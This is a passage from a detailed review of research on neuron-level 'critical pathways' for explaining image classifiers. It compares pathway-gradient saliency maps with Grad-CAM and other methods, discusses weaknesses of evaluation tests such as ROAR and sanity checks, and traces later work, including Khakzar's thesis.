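| InputIntGrad | 0.041 | 0.090 | 0.019 | 0.242 | 0.741 |
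| Grad-CAM | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.096 | 0.584 |
| NeuronMCT | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.117 | 0.580 |
| NeuronIntGrad | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.099 | 0.574 |
| NeuronIntGrad, smoothed | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.090 | 0.524 |

NeuronIntGrad did much better than pixel-level scores. Its LeRF area was about a quarter of InputIntGrad's on ImageNet and a ninth on Birdsnap.

However, InputIntGrad and NeuronIntGrad differ in how they compute their maps as well as in what they score. InputIntGrad multiplies each pixel by an average gradient, while the NeuronIntGrad map is just the gradient at a single point. The plain gradient is a cleaner comparison because it is the same map as NeuronIntGrad's with no neurons blocked. Blocking the low-scoring neurons reduced its LeRF area on ImageNet from 0.046 to 0.010, so restricting the gradient to a pathway does help. Testing a pathway of randomly chosen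 active neurons would have shown how much of the improvement comes from the scores.

NeuronIntGrad and Grad-CAM score about the same. NeuronIntGrad is slightly ahead in three columns and slightly behind in two, and the table has no error margins. The pathway maps have a value for every pixel, whereas Grad-CAM's map for ResNet-50 usually has 7 by 7 cells. Khakzar and colleagues see this finer detail as an advantage for users. It may be, but it brought little or no improvement in the scores in these tests.

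Only the smoothed version leads in both ROAR columns. The smoothing is a morphological opening, a standard image operation that removes small bright specks, keeps larger patches, and uses no information from the network. Khakzar and colleagues note that smooth maps seem to do better in ROAR and that this probably helps Grad-CAM. The table has no smoothed version of InputIntGrad.

### The missing comparison with pruning

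None of these tests compares contribution with pruning, because Khakzar and colleagues made no saliency maps from the DGR pathways. They write that doing so would be "senseless", since those pathways don't contain critical information. But they had found that the DGR pathways still roughly contained the critical neurons when the gates started at 1, so testing saliency maps from those pathways would have been useful.

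Their other reason is that Proposition 4 requires every neuron on the pathway to be active. But the distance formula uses the absolute value of $z$, so a dead neuron with a negative sum also has a distance to switching. The proof works almost unchanged for pathways with dead neurons. A dead neuron on a frozen pathway would pass no gradient.

The results support the claim that contribution pathways lead back to important pixels, but not the claim that pruning pathways fail to do so. PruneGrad, which uses pruning, also did best when the team ran the same three kinds of tests in 2019.

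### How far can the tests be trusted?

Later work has raised doubts about all three tests. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) showed that a map of pure noise gets an excellent score on the randomisation check, because two noise maps have nothing in common. This gives noisy methods such as the plain gradient an advantage.

They also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same when the last layers are randomised, because the earlier layers are still intact. If those earlier layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can make it affect the output. In a ResNet, skip connections also carry part of the signal past each block of layers. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of ResNet-34, the class scores before and after were still clearly correlated.

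Guided backpropagation does badly in this check, but it clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients in Binder and colleagues' own test, which blurred patches of the image. In Khakzar and colleagues' LeRF results for ImageNet, all three methods do about equally poorly. Binder and colleagues object only to using the check as the sole criterion or to rank methods.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* attributes the problem to the images. ImageNet photographs mostly show one centred object, so a method may highlight the right area even when the network is random. Yona and Greenfeld joined pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group of classes. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient each highlighted the relevant photograph when the network was trained, but highlighted both photographs when it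 was random. Yona and Greenfeld worry that the check, done properly, is too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. It is reassuring that pathway gradient passes, but this is little evidence that it is better than its rivals.

LeRF has the problem that ROAR was meant to solve. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper, 2024) studied similar tests without retraining and found that the network's output fluctuates as pixels turn black, possibly because the network classifies the black areas as another object. Instead of removing pixels, the paper made tiny adversarial changes to them. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, then ranked first among 16 methods. Khakzar et al. mention SmoothGrad as another remedy for unstable gradients but report no results for it.

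ROAR has a different weakness. If the class depends on whether an object is on the left or the right, a good map marks the object and ROAR removes it, but the new network learns to infer the class from the hole's position. Accuracy stays high, so the good map gets a bad score. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured this leak on CIFAR-10 by training a network only on the shapes of the removed areas. For one variant of integrated gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. InputIntGrad's poor ROAR result on the same dataset may partly reflect this leak.

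Their remedy, Remove and Debias (ROAD), fills each hole with a weighted average of the neighbouring pixels plus a little noise, so that the network can't easily detect where the hole was. With a fixed fill, removing the most relevant pixels first gave rankings unrelated to those from removing the least relevant first, with a correlation of −0.01 across eight methods. With the new fill, the correlation was 0.61. ROAD also made retraining unnecessary, which cut computing time to about 1% of what it had been. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes another remedy, Eval-X, which trains a network on images with randomly masked pixels so that the holes don't reveal the class. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) proposes ranking methods across several settings instead of one.

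In Khakzar and colleagues' results, the two removal orders broadly agree, with Grad-CAM and the neuron-based methods far ahead in all five columns. This makes the leak a less likely explanation for their lead. But the leading maps may share a smoother, more connected shape, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) found that shape alone can improve a ROAR score. A 2026 version of that paper lists the pathway paper among those that rely on ROAR.

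Researchers removed half of each image in a collection of bird photographs, without using a network to choose the pixels. A retrained network still reached 71% accuracy when they removed single pixels at random, but only 28% when they removed one random rectangle. They then blurred the maps from various attribution methods. Blurring can't add information about the network, yet it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. ROAD didn't solve this problem, since blurring improved its scores in 78 of 81 comparisons. The results for Grad-CAM were inconclusive because its maps are already coarse.

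This makes it hard to credit the pathways for the lead of the smoothed NeuronIntGrad maps. The advantage over InputIntGrad is much larger and also appears in LeRF, but connected areas may have an advantage there too. Song and colleagues recommend keeping ROAR but reporting each map's total variation, which measures how much it changes from pixel to pixel, alongside its score. Total variation for the pathway maps and for a smoothed InputIntGrad would help show how much of the difference comes from shape.

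## What did other researchers, and Khakzar himself, make of it?

Several later papers define their own pathways instead of testing the ones from the pathway paper. Lyu, Pang and Wang (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Pathways in a Deep Neural Network*, cite it for one of two ways to find a pathway, alongside Wang and colleagues' pruning. They object that both kinds of pathway "need to be learned by building models". This is true of DGR, which has to optimise its gates for every image, but not of NeuronMCT, which involves no learning.

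Lyu and colleagues trace each pixel separately through the network. They rotate the trained filters by 180 degrees and use them to spread the pixel forward layer by layer, stopping wherever a neuron was inactive for the original image. This gives each pixel's strength in each of VGG-16's 5,696 feature maps, including those of the pooling layers. They compared the resulting saliency maps only with Grad-CAM, by eye, on 12 small CIFAR-10 images, and did not test pathway gradient.

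Their result on adversarial images seems to conflict with that of Wang and colleagues, who found that an altered image's route came to resemble the target class in the higher layers. Lyu and colleagues took 400 groups of three images: an original, its altered version, and an ordinary image from the class that the network now assigned to the altered one. By their measure, the altered image was further from the ordinary image than the original was. But this measure combines all the layers, while Wang and colleagues looked at each layer separately. In the one example that Lyu and colleagues describe layer by layer, the altered image does move gradually towards the target.

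### Contribution scores in other hands

Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *NPC*, also chose neurons by contribution, but for software testing, to measure how thoroughly a set of test images exercises a network. An older measure counts the neurons that the images activate, and a few images can reach 100%. Xie and colleagues instead extracted a "critical decision path" for every training image, grouped similar paths within each class, and checked whether a new image followed a path unlike the ones already seen.

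Xie and colleagues find the path using layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network so that the scores in every layer add up to it. They keep the most relevant neurons in each layer, which avoids the pathway paper's bias towards later layers. When they masked the neurons on the path, the prediction changed in 98.9% of cases on average, so the predictions depended on those neurons. They cite Wang and colleagues but not the pathway paper, so their work parallels it but doesn't build on it.

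Vu, Nguyen and Thai (2022) also make this complaint about pruning in *NeuCEPT*. They fault Wang and colleagues because nothing guarantees that their sparse paths preserve the mechanism behind the original network's prediction. They describe the method as training another model, which is imprecise because DGR trains only the gates, but their concern is the same one that the pathway paper illustrates with dead neurons.

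Vu and colleagues, however, don't think contribution scores solve the problem. They want to know whether a network reaches the same answer in different ways, such as when it recognises both a single goldfish and a shoal as "goldfish". The neurons that distinguish these mechanisms can have low average activations, and attribution methods then tend to miss them. Both scores in the pathway paper multiply by the activation, so they can miss such neurons too. A neuron that is active for shoals and inactive for single fish gets a score of zero on a picture of a single fish, even though its inactivity helps identify the mechanism.

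Vu and colleagues instead look in each layer for the smallest set of neurons that makes the rest of the layer uninformative about the output. This requires many images of a class, whereas the pathway paper's method needs only one image. The two methods therefore measure different things, and a neuron can be important by one measure but not the other.

Vu and colleagues also had a better way to check their answer. They trained a network to recognise digits, then retrained it to report only whether a digit was even or odd. Such a network should still process a 2 differently from a 4, so they knew part of the mechanism in advance. The activations of the neurons they selected revealed the separate digits. The pathway paper had only pictures and saliency tests, with no known mechanism to check against.

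### When contributions cancel

A more basic difficulty is that one neuron can affect the output along many routes, some raising it and others lowering it. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) argue that scores for whole neurons don't show this. Their argument is about neuron-level methods in general, but it applies to NeuronMCT and NeuronIntGrad.

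A small example, not from their paper, shows the problem. Let a neuron with activation $a=1$ feed two others, $h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(2a)$ and $h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(2a)$, and let the output be $y=h_1-h_2$. NeuronMCT scores $h_1$ and $h_2$ at 2 each, but it scores $a$ at zero because a small change in $a$ doesn't change the output. The pathway would then include the two later neurons but not the one that feeds them.

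Liu and colleagues score single chains of neurons instead. For a chain that starts at pixel $i_0$ and passes through one neuron in each layer, the contribution is

$$C_{i_0,\dots,i_L}=\int_0^1\frac{\partial A^L_{i_L}}{\partial A^{L-1}_{i_{L-1}}}\cdots\frac{\partial A^1_{i_1}}{\partial A^0_{i_0}}\,\frac{\partial A^0_{i_0}}{\partial\alpha}\,d\alpha,$$

where $A^l_{i_l}$ is the activation of neuron $i_l$ in layer $l$, and $\alpha$ moves the image from the baseline to its actual values. In the example, the two chains through $a$ score 2 and −2. Adding up all the chains that start at one pixel gives that pixel's integrated gradient. Adding up those that pass through one neuron gives a neuron score similar to NeuronIntGrad, except that it scales the image and not the layer's activations. For a whole channel, the sum is the score from contribution decomposition, a 2026 method by Melander and colleagues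 that studies patterns of contributions within a layer.

Real networks contain such cancellations. In a small network for handwritten digits, Liu and colleagues examined a neuron that was strongly active on images of a 3 but contributed little to the score for "3". The neuron had 16,384 routes to that score, and the positive and negative routes cancelled. Its routes to the scores for 8 and 9 were about as strong, but its net effect on those scores was large. Liu and colleagues picked this neuron because its activation and contribution didn't match, so the example doesn't show how common cancellation is.

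The number of chains grows exponentially with depth. A network with 12 hidden layers of 128 neurons has about $10^{28}$ chains. Liu and colleagues find the strongest ones without listing them all, by discarding groups that cannot contain a strong enough chain. In their tests, the running time grew in proportion to the number of chains requested. They ran the 12-layer network on a laptop, but that network is far smaller than VGG-16.

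Cancellation doesn't necessarily spoil a pathway gradient map. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both on the pathway, the gradients that reach $a$ through them cancel, so the pixels get the same value whether or not $a$ is frozen. Cancellation is a more serious problem for the claim that the highest-scoring neurons carry the critical information.

Researchers have also used neuron scores to study language models. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues use gradient-based attribution to trace circuits through the ordinary neurons in a language model's multilayer perceptrons, the blocks that process each token separately. This is similar to the pathway paper's approach, but in a very different kind of network. Arora and colleagues found that these neurons give as sparse a description as the features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to re-express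 the activations with only a few active features at a time. Researchers often use such features in place of neurons, and the paper challenges the view that individual neurons are too hard to interpret.

### What the team did next

Khakzar and his co-authors soon reused the pathway paper's neuron scores to describe a network's prediction in words. In *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models* (2021), which Khakzar includes in his thesis, they studied networks that read chest X-rays. They labelled a channel with a medical finding if the area where the channel was most active overlapped enough with the areas annotated for that finding. They then scored the neurons with the NeuronIntGrad formula, without selecting a pathway, added up the absolute scores in each channel, and reported the label of the highest-scoring channel. For several X-rays of severe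 COVID-19, that label was "consolidation", meaning lung tissue filled with fluid or other material.

Another follow-up kept the idea of going through the neurons to reach the pixels, but changed how to measure importance. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, started from information bottleneck attribution (IBA). IBA mixes noise $\epsilon$ into a layer's activations $R$:

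$$Z=\lambda R+(1-\lambda)\epsilon .$$

It then looks for the mask $\lambda$ that uses noise to remove as much information as possible while keeping the prediction, which leaves the information the network needs.

IBA works best in deep layers, where its assumption about the distribution of activations is reasonable, but deep layers give blurry maps. To get a sharp map, Zhang and colleagues developed InputIBA. They first find the mask in a deep layer of VGG-16, then train a generative model to find a pixel mask that produces a matching distribution of activations in that layer. They use this pixel mask as the starting assumption for a second bottleneck, placed on the image itself. InputIBA took 24 seconds per image on a high-end graphics card, whereas pathway gradient with NeuronMCT needs only two passes through the network.

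InputIBA did best on ImageNet when the team inserted or deleted pixels in order of their scores. In ROAR on CIFAR-10, Grad-CAM and another smooth method did slightly better, but smoothing InputIBA's maps closed the gap. That matches the smoothing results in the pathway paper. InputIBA also scored highest, at 0.476, on a measure of how well the map stays inside a hand-drawn box. Guided backpropagation, which the team considers a mere reconstruction of the image, was joint second with 0.421, so sharp maps can score well on this measure whether or not they explain the network.

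Integrated gradients and DeepSHAP, which both approximate the Shapley value, did poorly in all of these tests. Zhang and colleagues write that many researchers treat the Shapley value as the ultimate solution, but that their own results tell "another story". Three of them, Khakzar, Kim and Navab, had used the Shapley value to justify neuron scores earlier the same year. The results concern pixels, so they are consistent with the pathway paper's claim that contributions are better computed for neurons. But Zhang and colleagues mention pathway gradient in only one line, among related methods, and leave it out of the comparison.

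### A test with a known answer

In *Do Explanations Explain?*, Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) moved from making maps to testing them. They used the network to generate test images, so that they would know which parts mattered. Starting with random noise, they adjusted the pixels in a small patch until the network gave a high score for a chosen class, $a$. At the same time, they adjusted a second, "null" patch to produce a high score for a different class, $b$, and penalised any change it caused in the score for $a$, both with and without the first patch. A good explanation of the score for $a$ should therefore assign no importance to the null patch.

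They made 1,000 such images and built three related tests. In the first, each of two patches determines the score of a different class, and the map should shift from one patch to the other when the class being explained changes. In the second, there is only one patch, and the map should not highlight it when explaining a class it doesn't affect. In the third, the saturation test, either of two patches is enough for the full score, so both should get credit. Lower is better in the first three columns below, and higher is better in the last.

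| Method | Null patch | Two classes, two patches | Two classes, one patch | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremal perturbation | 0.047 | 0.039 | 0.759 | −0.680 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.135 | 0.176 | 0.050 | 0.243 |
| IBA | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.295 | −0.223 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.452 | 0.469 | 0.845 | −0.571 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.534 | 0.344 | 0.759 | 0.212 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.704 | 0.555 | 0.979 | 0.703 |
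| Plain gradient | 0.835 | 0.469 | 0.684 | 0.310 |
| DeepSHAP | 1.03 | 0.507 | 0.934 | 0.221 |
| FullGrad | 1.00 | 0.931 | 0.951 | −0.130 |

Grad-CAM is the only method that does well in all of the first three tests. Extremal perturbation searches for the smallest region that preserves the prediction, so it tends to pick only one of the two patches in the saturation test. Guided backpropagation has the best saturation score, but it also highlights null patches, and Khakzar and colleagues warn against taking that score as evidence that it divides credit fairly.

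Pathway gradient is missing from this table as well. Khakzar and colleagues mention it among related methods, but say they chose methods to test that were common in the literature, plus a few recent ones. Testing it would have been informative because it is a plain gradient with most of the neurons blocked, and the plain gradient gives a lot of credit to null patches while Grad-CAM gives them little. Pathway gradient performed on par with Grad-CAM in the pathway paper's own tests, but those tests removed pixels from real photographs, for which the correct attribution was unknown.

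Pathway gradient might not have passed the null-patch test easily. The optimisation only makes the null patch's net effect on class $a$ small, so the patch may still activate some neurons that raise the score and others that lower it by the same amount. NeuronMCT ignores the sign of a neuron's effect, so both groups could end up on the pathway. Pathway gradient also passes back through all the layers, including the early ones, where other methods did worse. When Khakzar and colleagues applied Grad-CAM++ to the earliest group of layers in a ResNet instead of the last, its null-patch score rose from 0.453 to 0.827, and IBA's rose from 0.211 to 0.315.

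The test itself has limits. Khakzar and colleagues write that their framework guarantees the null patch contributes nothing, but an optimiser can only make the change in the score small. They also describe balancing the competing goals as difficult. A patch on a background of noise looks very different from a photograph, so a method could behave differently on real images.

### Khakzar's view in 2023

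Khakzar included the pathway paper as the fifth chapter of his thesis, submitted in January 2023, where he called the attribution problem "far from solved". Different methods pick out different features for the same prediction, and he thought that many people who used them didn't know this. He was mainly worried about medicine. In the team's earlier work on chest X-rays, the gradient had highlighted different areas from class activation maps, the method that Grad-CAM extends. A doctor who saw only one of the maps could easily take it as evidence that the network had based its prediction on the disease.

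The evaluations also conflict, and Khakzar doesn't choose between them. Removing pixels shows their immediate effect on the output, though part of that effect may come from the image looking unnatural. Retraining shows whether the pixels carry information that generalises to new images. Once other tests have shown that a map is reliable, comparing it with a hand-drawn box can show whether the map is precise enough to be useful. On this view, two tests can rank the same methods differently without either being wrong.

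That position is reasonable, but it weakens an argument in the pathway paper. Khakzar and colleagues had taken their maps' good scores as confirmation that the pathways encode critical input features. If each test measures a different kind of relevance, a good score on one test confirms only that the pathways are critical in that test's sense. Khakzar nevertheless repeats the original argument in his introduction to the chapter.

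He had also become more sceptical of the Shapley value. In the thesis he calls it "short-sighted" to think about attribution only in terms of removing evidence. The usual axioms are mostly based on removal, so they favour methods that also rely on it. Even an exact Shapley value for every pixel wouldn't be enough for him, because it would leave open how to group the pixels. He planned to work on this question next.

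Khakzar reports a finding from other researchers that bears on how much the neuron scores matter. In a method that searches for the smallest sufficient part of an image, they stopped the gradient from passing through neurons that were inactive for the original image. This alone did much to prevent meaningless masks, without any ranking of the active neurons. The same effect may partly explain the pathway paper's clean pictures of figs. Khakzar compares the researchers' finding to a result from PruneGrad, in which the team restricted the network to a critical pathway, searched for an adversarial change to the image, and found that the change fell on relevant pixels.

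His wording on pruning still varies. He writes in the abstract that the pruning objective does not identify critical pathways, but in the conclusion that it does not "necessarily" lead to them. He also hypothesizes in the conclusion that critical pathways are those made up of critical neurons. His hypothesis for why neurons help to find the right pixels is that they capture how pixels depend on one another, and he says that establishing the importance of such groups of pixels needs further work.
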